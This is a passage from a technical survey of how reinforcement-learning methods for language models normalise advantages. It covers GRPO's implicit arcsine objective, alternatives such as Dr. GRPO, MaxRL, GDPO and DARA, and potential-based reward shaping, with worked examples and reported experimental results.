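$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

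GRPO with large groups therefore performs gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, averaged over prompts, instead of on the success rate $p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derived this result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* derived it independently. Statisticians have long used the same function to transform measured proportions, because it makes the sampling noise roughly equal at every success rate.

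For a single prompt, both objectives are highest at $p = 1$, and the expected update points in the same direction for both. Across prompts, they differ in the weight they give to gains at different success rates. Raising a success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to the arcsine objective, while raising one from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds 0.64. The two objectives can therefore rank models differently. For example, one model might solve each of two prompts 60% of the time, while another always solves the first and solves the second 15% of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 60% against 57.5%, but the lower summed arcsine score, 3.54 against 3.94.

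The weight on each unit of progress is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. It equals 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated what this would do on Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates and treating each prompt as a separate logit. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from prompts between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

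Those figures assume very large groups. The effect is much weaker in small groups, because extreme prompts so often produce groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which give no update. At a 5% success rate, Bay and Yearick found that groups of eight produce only 54% of the large-group gradient on average, and reaching 95% of it would take groups of 69. The identity also implies that a prompt's weight can never exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. With groups of eight, the weight stays between 1.86 and 2.65, so the most extreme prompt gets at most 43% more weight than a half-solved one. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, dividing by the spread raised the extreme prompts' share of the gradient only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

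### Bias or chosen objective

The researchers who introduced Dr. GRPO in 2025 called the extra weight a "question-level difficulty bias" and dropped the division to remove it. The mathematics supports this if the aim is to raise average accuracy, because only the undivided update follows the gradient of average accuracy. The extra weight on nearly solved prompts is particularly hard to justify. When a model gets seven answers out of eight right, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, although the model has little left to learn from the prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this emphasis on easy prompts may be one reason models trained with GRPO lose variety in their answers, but does not test this.

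Extreme prompts also provide the least evidence. A lone success may be a lucky guess or an answer that the checker wrongly accepted, and dividing by the spread triples its effect.

Dividing by the spread can be defended on the grounds that average accuracy is only one possible goal. If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, doubling that rate barely raises average accuracy, but it nearly doubles how often a group contains both right and wrong answers, so the model can learn from the prompt sooner. A trainer who wants the model to solve new kinds of problems may accept some loss of accuracy on familiar ones in exchange. On this view, dividing by the spread is a choice of objective, and trainers can choose an objective other than the arcsine.

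Bay and Yearick's simulation illustrates the benefit. They gave each artificial prompt a single logit and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math, then trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of that gap may come from taking larger steps on all prompts, since the division at least doubles every update. The prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on a hard prompt could not reduce success on an easier one, whereas in a real model it can.

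Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a general rule that covers both sides of the disagreement. The rule takes any increasing function $F(p)$ of the success rate as the objective and multiplies each undivided advantage by the slope of $F$ at the group's observed success rate. Setting $F = p$ gives Dr. GRPO, and setting $F = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ gives GRPO. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate is another option, which keeps the emphasis on hard prompts and removes it from easy ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar weighting to train its reasoning model Kimi 1.5, sampling prompts in proportion to their failure rates.

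### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

A common compromise subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that does this. All prompts in a batch share one divisor, so dividing does not change their relative weights. The divisor still adapts to the overall scale of the rewards, and because it comes from many prompts, a single lopsided group barely affects it.

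In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly and compared dividing by each group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. They cut off answers at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so many groups of 16 contained only one or two right answers. The largest advantage was 3.75 with the group's standard deviation and 1.88 with the batch's. A single right answer in a group of 16 receives exactly 3.75 if the software uses the common formula for standard deviation that divides by $G-1$.

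The runs earned similar rewards for most of training, but the reward with group-level division dropped sharply near step 280. That run's accuracy on a school mathematics competition fell below 5% in the middle of training, while the run with batch-level division stayed above 10%. Bian and colleagues explain that large advantages quickly push the policy away from the one that generated the answers. When the trainer makes several updates from each batch, clipping then discards much of the remaining signal. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single comparison in a setting where successes are unusually rare.

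Hu and colleagues report a much more dramatic result from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and testing it on the 2025 questions. GRPO reached 95% on the training questions and 0% on the 2025 questions, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per question, REINFORCE++ scored 40.0 on the 2025 questions and GRPO scored 0.4. The model trained with GRPO had evidently memorised the answers, since its responses averaged 30 tokens, compared with 425 for REINFORCE++.

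This is weak evidence about the division, however, because the main version of REINFORCE++ also replaces the group's mean with the batch's mean and uses a different penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single baseline for all prompts, a wrong answer to a hard question gets the same advantage as a wrong answer to an easy one, which itself changes training. Thirty questions are also far fewer than people normally train on.

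### Dividing by the mean

The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, called MaxRL, goes in the opposite direction from Dr. GRPO and puts even more weight on hard prompts. It divides by the group's mean reward:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

With one right answer in eight, the advantages are +7 for the right answer and −1 for each wrong one. With four right they are +1 and −1, and with seven they are about +0.14 and −1.

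Supervised learning usually maximises the log-probability of the correct answer. The same objective for the success rate is $\log p$, whose gradient is $\nabla_\theta p / p$. This gradient equals the average score of a right answer, so the trainer can estimate it by averaging the scores of the right answers alone. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 adds up the same scores but divides by the number of all answers, which gives $\nabla_\theta p$. Subtracting the average score of the whole group reduces noise and leads to the formula above.

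A finite group can't estimate $\log p$ exactly, because it may contain no right answers. What it estimates instead involves pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The logarithm's gradient is an infinite sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

With $G$ answers, MaxRL uses the first $G-1$ terms of this sum, while ordinary REINFORCE uses only the first term for any $G$. Sampling more answers therefore reduces noise in both methods, but with MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to $\log p$.

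The table below shows the weight on each unit of progress, relative to the weight for a prompt that the model solves half the time. The finite-group figures come from the formulas above.

| Method | Success rate 5% | Success rate 50% | Success rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division, or one divisor for the batch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
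| GRPO times failure rate, very large groups | 4.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| MaxRL, groups of 8 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MaxRL, very large groups | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares these objectives on several tasks. The difference was clearest on mazes, where a model with about 3 million parameters trained for 9,000 steps on a set of a million mazes. RLOO, which doesn't divide, did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with 4. GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 16.

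A model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for up to 50 passes through the training set. With RLOO and GRPO, its single-attempt accuracy peaked after about 10 passes. With MaxRL, accuracy rose more slowly at first, but overtook the other two after about 30 passes and ended higher. MaxRL also kept more variety in the model's answers. When allowed many attempts per problem, the model ended up solving far fewer problems with RLOO and GRPO than it did before training, whereas with MaxRL it solved more than before for much of training.

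The gains were smaller with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to solve as many problems as GRPO when a perfect checker picks out the right answers. This helps in programming or formal proofs, where a good checker exists, but is less useful where the user sees only one answer. The method requires right-or-wrong rewards because the link to $\log p$ depends on them.

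### Tests that removed the division

Other tests have found that the division matters little, or matters for reasons unrelated to difficulty weighting. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt and 1,024 answers per batch. Dropping the division made training on the easy problems more stable and improved accuracy on the test problems, but it made little difference when the models trained on the hard ones.

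The omitted standard deviation was computed over the whole batch and shared by all prompts, so this result reflects the size of the steps, not the balance between easy and hard prompts. On the easy problems, the model soon got nearly everything right and the standard deviation fell sharply. At a success rate of 98%, for example, it is 0.14, so dividing by it makes every advantage about seven times larger. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high, so dividing by it had little more effect than a somewhat higher learning rate.

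Liu and colleagues also kept the group's mean, and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Changing the divisor alters the balance between prompts, but it also alters the step size, because the batch's standard deviation includes differences between prompts and is usually larger. The researchers attribute the improvement to the smaller updates, but their design can't separate the two effects.

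*Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, compared dividing by the spread within each group, dividing by the spread across a small batch, and not dividing. It found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how fast answers grew longer. The team chose the small-batch version.

Their training data help to explain this. The team had filtered 501,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 by removing those that earlier models never solved or solved very often, and during training they dropped groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. For success rates between 20% and 80%, GRPO's weight varies only between 2 and 2.5, even with very large groups, so dividing by the spread does little to reweight a data set without extreme prompts.

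Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on GSM8K. Each of the 80 training steps used 32 questions with eight answers each, and each variant ran with two random seeds. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526 in its reference run, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544. Across four variants, including MaxRL and one without a baseline, the two-seed averages ranged from 0.497 to 0.537. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 0.018, so Dr. GRPO's lead over GRPO is no larger than the difference a change of seed can make. The Dr. GRPO runs also used a different rule for answer length, so even a clear lead would not have isolated the effect of dividing by the spread.

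The run was also short. Its 80 steps of 32 questions covered 2,560 questions, less than half of the training set, whereas MaxRL needed about 30 passes through GSM8K to overtake the other methods. A method that favours hard prompts gives up some easy gains at first, so a short test is likely to miss its benefits. Hou's result is therefore compatible with the MaxRL experiments. The wording of the prompt did affect performance in Hou's set-up. Without worked examples, the model solved 0.08% of the questions and almost every group was all wrong. Three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3%.

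Hou also made the checker reverse 10% of its marks at random. In two runs, accuracy rose by 91% and 106% as much as it had with the accurate checker. Averaged over many answers, such errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers to 80% of its size and add a constant. Hou argues that GRPO's normalisation cancels both effects exactly, but it cancels only the constant, because the errors themselves add to the standard deviation. With very large groups, a prompt with a 5% success rate would normally get 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, but these errors reduce that to 1.4 times. An unreliable checker therefore removes much of the emphasis on hard prompts that the division is supposed to provide. The runs probably did so well more because of averaging over many answers and the optimiser's own rescaling than because of GRPO's normalisation.

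### Training on random rewards

If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, no change to the policy can raise the expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this to test whether an algorithm follows the gradient. They were following up an earlier finding that GRPO could improve Qwen models' mathematics even with random rewards.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with four algorithms. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, a method that approximates natural policy gradient, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. The researchers attribute these changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation, which can make an update differ from the true gradient.

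Of these two shortcuts, dividing by the group's standard deviation is unlikely to cause systematic drift. With random rewards, every answer in a group is equally likely to receive any of the group's advantages. Those advantages sum to zero with or without the division, so each answer's average advantage is zero. Division can still make individual runs wander further because it enlarges the updates, and this would show up as a gain with one seed and a loss with another.

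Oertell and colleagues also found a consistent bias, though, on a task with two equally good actions. GRPO tended to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. If both actions draw their rewards from the same distribution, the argument about advantages that sum to zero applies here too, and clipping is the more likely cause. Clipping typically stops rewarding an increase once an action's probability has risen by 20%. An action that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, while one that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it.

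To settle this, an experiment would have to switch off clipping but keep the division. That is easy when the trainer makes one update per batch, but risky when it makes many. In a separate test with 32 updates per batch, Hou found that runs without clipping ended 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points below the standard run, while runs with clipping ended almost level with it.

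## Normalising graded and combined rewards

When a checker marks answers right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages in a group of eight by at most three. A graded reward removes this limit. If a reward model gives eight equally good answers scores spaced evenly between 0.70 and 0.71, the division multiplies the differences by about 300.

### Large and small gaps in quality

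*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two groups of three answers. In one, the best answer is far better than the worst, and in the other, all three are nearly equal.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.41 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
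| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes trivial differences in quality affect the policy as strongly as large ones. The squared advantages in every group add up to the number of answers, however close the scores were. Only the relative spacing of the scores within the group still affects the update.

Dividing by each group's spread is useful when the size of a gap means different things for different prompts. A reward model might spread its scores for poems between 0.2 and 0.9 but keep its scores for factual answers between 0.50 and 0.55, even though the differences matter equally. The division puts both prompts on the same scale, much as Pop-Art did for Atari games with different scores. It would also have helped with the compressed reward model that Razin and colleagues built, which ranked answers perfectly but made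 training slow because the gaps between its scores were so small.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does harm when small gaps between scores consist mostly of scoring errors. Suppose the scorer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score, and the group is large. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4, the typical error in a normalised advantage is about 0.05. If the true quality also has a standard deviation of only 0.02, the error is about 0.71, and if all the answers are equally good, it is 1. Without the division, the error would be 0.02 in all three cases.

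Random errors in the scores average out over many answers, so they mainly make the updates noisier. A systematic bias, such as one towards long answers, remains however many answers are scored. When the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, their scores differ only because of this bias, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it as much weight as a real difference in quality.

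### A test with rubric scores

Weng and colleagues wanted a reward for tasks without a single right answer, such as writing or giving advice. For each training prompt, GPT-5 wrote a rubric of weighted criteria in advance. A judge model then marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gave the answer an overall score out of ten. A short program checked any constraint in the prompt that could be verified automatically, such as a word limit. The reward was a weighted average of these components, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

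To test the division, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in two ways. One version divided by each group's standard deviation. The other subtracted the group's mean and multiplied the result by 6 in every group. The two did about equally well at first, but the version without the division then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and in reward on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

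The late divergence fits the noise explanation. Weng and colleagues observe that answers to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training progresses, so scoring errors should make up more of the remaining gaps. To measure how unreliable the scores were, they scored the same 16 answers ten times for each of 100 prompts. An answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time when the reward left out the program checks, and 11.8% of the time when it included them. For all of these prompts, some answers met more of the checkable constraints than others, so the checks had real differences to detect.

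Weng and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnostic experiment and not a main result, because the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a different model from the one in their main training runs. It is also a single comparison, and the factor of 6 makes it harder to interpret. Multiplying by 6 is equivalent to dividing by the standard deviation only in groups where the standard deviation is 1/6. In the example above, multiplying by 6 would give advantages of ±3 in the first group and ±0.3 in the second, while dividing gives ±1.22 in both. The test may therefore have changed the typical size of the updates as well as the balance between groups.

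### Tiny gaps between images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using groups of eight images per prompt and a reward model that scored each image separately. With the reward model HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but the images became heavily oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

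The researchers blame dividing by the spread. Images for the same prompt often received almost identical scores, so the division turned negligible gaps into large advantages, which they call illusory advantage. HPSv2 had the smaller spread within groups, and training with it went wrong sooner. They derive an update proportional to $1/\sigma$, but this overstates the effect. The gaps shrink along with $\sigma$, so a group with a tiny spread gets an update of ordinary size. That update is still a problem because it may reflect only the scorer's quirks.

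To fix this, the researchers replaced the scores with win rates but kept the division. A second model compared the images in pairs, and each image's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. On UniGenBench, the researchers' own test of how well images match their prompts, the original model scored 61.30. Training on UnifiedReward scores raised this to 63.62, and training on win rates raised it to 69.46, without the oversaturation or the dark drift. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparison outcomes at random to simulate unreliable comparisons, the win-rate version still scored 67.92.

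Win rates discard the size of the gaps between scores, so they can't have worked by restoring the difference between large and small gaps. If the comparisons put eight images in a consistent order, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Dividing by their standard deviation then always gives advantages between −1.53 and +1.53, whether the images are nearly identical or very different. With raw scores, a single image that stands out slightly can have an advantage as high as 2.65, so win rates limit the influence of one outlier.

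In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, which changed the form of the reward but not the scorer. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, but the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.62 to 64.32. Most of the gain on that test therefore came from the model that compared pairs directly. None of the comparisons removed only the division, so they don't show how much of the original failure it caused. The evidence for that failure is also mainly example images. The model trained with HPSv2 still did slightly better than the original model on three quality scorers not used in training.

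### Adding rewards before normalising

Many trainers reward several things at once, such as a correct answer, the required format and a reasonable length. The simplest method adds the parts and normalises the total, which can hide differences between answers. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one that is correct but badly formatted, four that are wrong but well formatted, and three that are wrong and badly formatted. Each part of the reward is 1 or 0.

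| Answers | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage if the total is normalised | Advantage if each part is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| Four wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Three wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Normalising the total reward gives the correct answer the same advantage as the well-formatted wrong ones. Normalising correctness and format separately before adding them gives the correct answer a higher advantage, because it triples the differences in correctness but only doubles those in format. Correctness therefore counts 1.5 times as much as format in this group.

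The weights change even more when the parts have different scales. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 1.5 within a group, format has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. If the trainer normalises the total, correctness accounts for 90% of the variance in the advantages and format for 10%. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, warns that the part with the most variance can dominate even when the designer meant several parts to matter. Normalising each part before adding them gives both an equal share.

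### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each part of the reward within its group, adds the results, and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as designers add more parts. Without it, some runs failed to converge. To make one part matter more, a designer has to weight it after normalising it, because normalisation would cancel a weight applied earlier.

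The main argument for normalising each part of a reward separately is that normalising the total loses information about differences between groups. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two right-or-wrong parts. If the totals are 0 and 1, normalising the total gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the second answer now succeeds on both parts. Normalising each part before adding them gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second.

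Separate normalisation doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues describe three answers with marks of 1, 1 and 0 on one part and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and state that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. The advantages for each part are non-zero, but the second part's are the negatives of the first part's, so they cancel when the two parts have equal weights.

The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One part of the reward, between −3 and 3, measured how well the tool calls matched the reference, and the other gave 1 for the correct format and 0 otherwise. With four answers per question and five runs per method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave these results:

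| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the total | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO on the total, without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model didn't learn the format at all. The difference in scale is a plausible explanation. The division doesn't change the balance between the two parts within a group, but it does change the balance between groups. When all four answers have equally good tool calls and differ only in format, dividing by the small spread makes the update about as large as those from other groups. Without the division, that update is small compared with those from groups where correctness varies by several points. The amplification that makes scoring noise worse can therefore also help the model learn a part of the reward that has a small scale and an exact checker.

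The second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and, separately, answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were binary, so scale was no longer an issue. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% on AIME, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. After 500 steps with GDPO, it scored 29.4% and 6.5% of its answers were too long. With GRPO, it scored 23.1% and 10.8% were too long. GDPO's advantage was therefore that it shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps.

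Under both methods, the model learned the easier length reward first, to the detriment of correctness. Lowering that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how many answers were too long. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, which removes the incentive to give short, wrong ones. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, though its share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, the same change gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers.

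### Weighting parts by how often they vary

Normalising each part gives it equal influence only in the groups where it varies. If no answer in a group has the right format, the format reward contributes nothing there. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, work out what this means for a whole batch. They add up a part's squared advantages over all the answers and call the total its advantage energy. With the standard deviation computed using $G-1$, it is

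$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1)$$

where $B$ is the number of groups, $G$ is the number of answers in each, and $\pi_k$ is the share of groups in which part $k$ varies. For a right-or-wrong part, $\pi_k$ is the share of groups that are not unanimous on that part.

Their method, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), makes up for this by multiplying each part's advantages by

$$w_k = \min\left(5,\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\max}}{\pi_k}}\right)$$

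where $\pi_{\max}$ belongs to the part that varies most often. The square root appears because doubling the advantages quadruples their squares. The method recalculates the weights for every batch, and the cap of 5 limits how far a few groups can dominate. A part that never varies in the batch gets no extra weight, since there is nothing to amplify.

The next table uses the formulas to compare how much influence a rarely earned part has under each method. It shows the expected energy of a right-or-wrong part with a 5% success rate, divided by that of one with a 50% success rate.

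| Method | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Normalise each part (GDPO) | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Normalise each part and weight by density (DARA) | 1 | 1 |

GDPO helps the rare part of the reward a lot with groups of 16 but barely with groups of four, because most groups of four contain no success to amplify. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the group size while keeping the number of answers per step at 2,048. GDPO learned the tool-calling format slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 or 32.

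DARA mostly made learning faster. With groups of four, the median format reward of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By step 100 the differences from GDPO were small. The standard version of DARA averaged 51.2% accuracy in tool calling and 97.6% correct format, compared with 50.4% and 97.1% for GDPO. DARA was more useful when the researchers added a third reward for keeping the reasoning to 16 words. GDPO's format score then dropped to 94.4%, while DARA's was still 97.4%.

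A larger weight amplifies a part's noise as much as its signal, so it can't make the few available comparisons more reliable. It also strengthens penalties, so a correct answer that is slightly too long, for example, can get a large negative advantage from the length reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested a version that applies the extra weight only to positive advantages.

They compared both versions on mathematics problems with the same two rewards as in the GDPO experiments. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B after 50 steps, averaged over five benchmarks:

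| Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 56.2% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 9.7% |
| GDPO | 57.5% | 6.8% |
| DARA, positive advantages only | 58.3% | 3.7% |
| DARA, all advantages | 56.0% | 1.1% |

The standard version enforced the length limit best but had the lowest accuracy. GRPO was more accurate than GDPO on all three models in the experiment, whereas Liu and colleagues generally found the opposite after 500 steps. GRPO declined late in their runs, which may explain the difference. If so, GDPO's benefit on this task would appear only in long training.

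The loss of accuracy follows from how DARA measures rarity. A part of the reward varies in few groups when the model either almost never earns it or almost always does. Most answers soon met the length limit, so DARA put more and more weight on the remaining violations. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, this brought compliance to 99% by step 50 or 56, depending on the version, compared with step 142 for GDPO. Adjusting the weight during training was still better than setting it high from the start. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a fixed weight of 5 on length lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% for the positive-only version and from 46.7% to 46.0% for the standard one.

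Zheng and colleagues also describe a method called SA-MRPO, which reduces a part's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. It would therefore favour a rarely earned part over a nearly mastered one, but they did not test it.

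## Rewards for the quality of each action

Normalising a terminal reward changes the size of the updates, but every action in an episode still gets the same credit. A designer can add rewards during the episode to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Some of these rewards change which behaviour is best, some change only the noise in the updates, and some make learning much faster.

### Shaping with a potential

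Adding rewards to guide the agent, known as shaping, can defeat its own purpose, for example by making it profitable to approach the goal, back away and approach it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the state, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

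to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential is usually a guess at how promising the state is. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a grid where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. A sensible potential there is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the cost of the remaining steps. Without discounting, a move towards the goal then earns an extra 1.25 and a move away loses 1.25.

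The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged takes one line. Over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent's actions can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

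When episodes do end, the potential has to be zero in the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the worse exit looks better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1. The condition applies wherever an episode stops, even if the agent has only run out of time. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

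This condition also explains why subtracting a constant from every reward is safe only in some tasks. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant shift is shaping with a constant potential. Subtracting $c$ at every step corresponds to $\Phi = c/(1-\gamma)$. In an episodic task, the potential must fall to zero at the end, so the last step needs an adjustment. Without it, the shift can change the best policy.

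Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward is safe in every environment. If an added reward doesn't come from a potential, its total must differ between two paths from the same state. In some environment, the agent will have to choose between those paths, and the one with the smaller addition will have a slightly higher original reward, so the added reward will reverse the choice. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that this holds even if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided the agent could have control over which of the possible ones occur.

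In a single known environment, other forms can be safe too. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with any exploration bonus and adjusts it only where the agent's critics indicate that it would change which action is best. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, this method beat an agent with an unmodified exploration bonus, whereas none of the earlier methods for preserving the best policy did. One of those earlier methods gives the bonus throughout the episode and takes it all back at the last step, as a potential that falls to zero would.

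Shaping can change how quickly an agent finds the best policy, even when it leaves that policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that a Q-learning agent with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential $\Phi(s)$ added to all its value estimates for state $s$. The two agents also behave identically under most rules for choosing actions, because those rules depend only on the differences between estimates in the same state.

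A poor match between the potential and the initial estimates can remove that head start. Müller and Kudenko used the best achievable return from each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning converged quickly when its estimates started at zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or −1. With this potential, the best actions earn a shaped reward of zero and all others earn less. A learner that starts at 1 lowers its estimate of every action it tries, so it has to try them all, while one that starts at −1 may keep choosing the first mediocre action it tries.

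### Potential shaping as a baseline

REINFORCE has no value estimates to initialise, so shaping affects it differently. Suppose the potential is zero at the end of the episode. Starting the sum at step $t$ instead of at the beginning gives the shaped return that REINFORCE would use for the action at that step:

$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l\, \tilde r_{t+l} = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\tilde r$ is the shaped reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that this is the original return minus a baseline. The potential depends on the state but not on the action, so it leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise. However well the designer chooses the potential, shaping can't enlarge the expected gradient of a method that uses full returns.

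Potential-based shaping can do little to help with reward A from the ten-step task, which gives 1 at the end if all ten actions were right. Suppose the potential is 0.1 for each right action so far and falls to zero when the episode ends. Each right action among the first nine then earns 0.1 immediately, which looks like reward B, but the last step subtracts all the shaping reward the agent has accumulated, so the expected gradient for each logit is still 1/2048.

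If $k$ of the first nine actions were right, the return that REINFORCE uses for the tenth action is $R - 0.1k$, where $R$ is the original reward. The tenth action has no effect on $k$, so subtracting $0.1k$ only adds noise. At the start of training, the mean square of this return is 0.224, compared with 0.00098 for $R$ alone. The variance of the tenth logit's gradient estimate rises about 230-fold, and the number of episodes needed for signal to equal noise rises from 1,023 to about 235,000. The first logit is unaffected because the potential is zero at the start of each episode.

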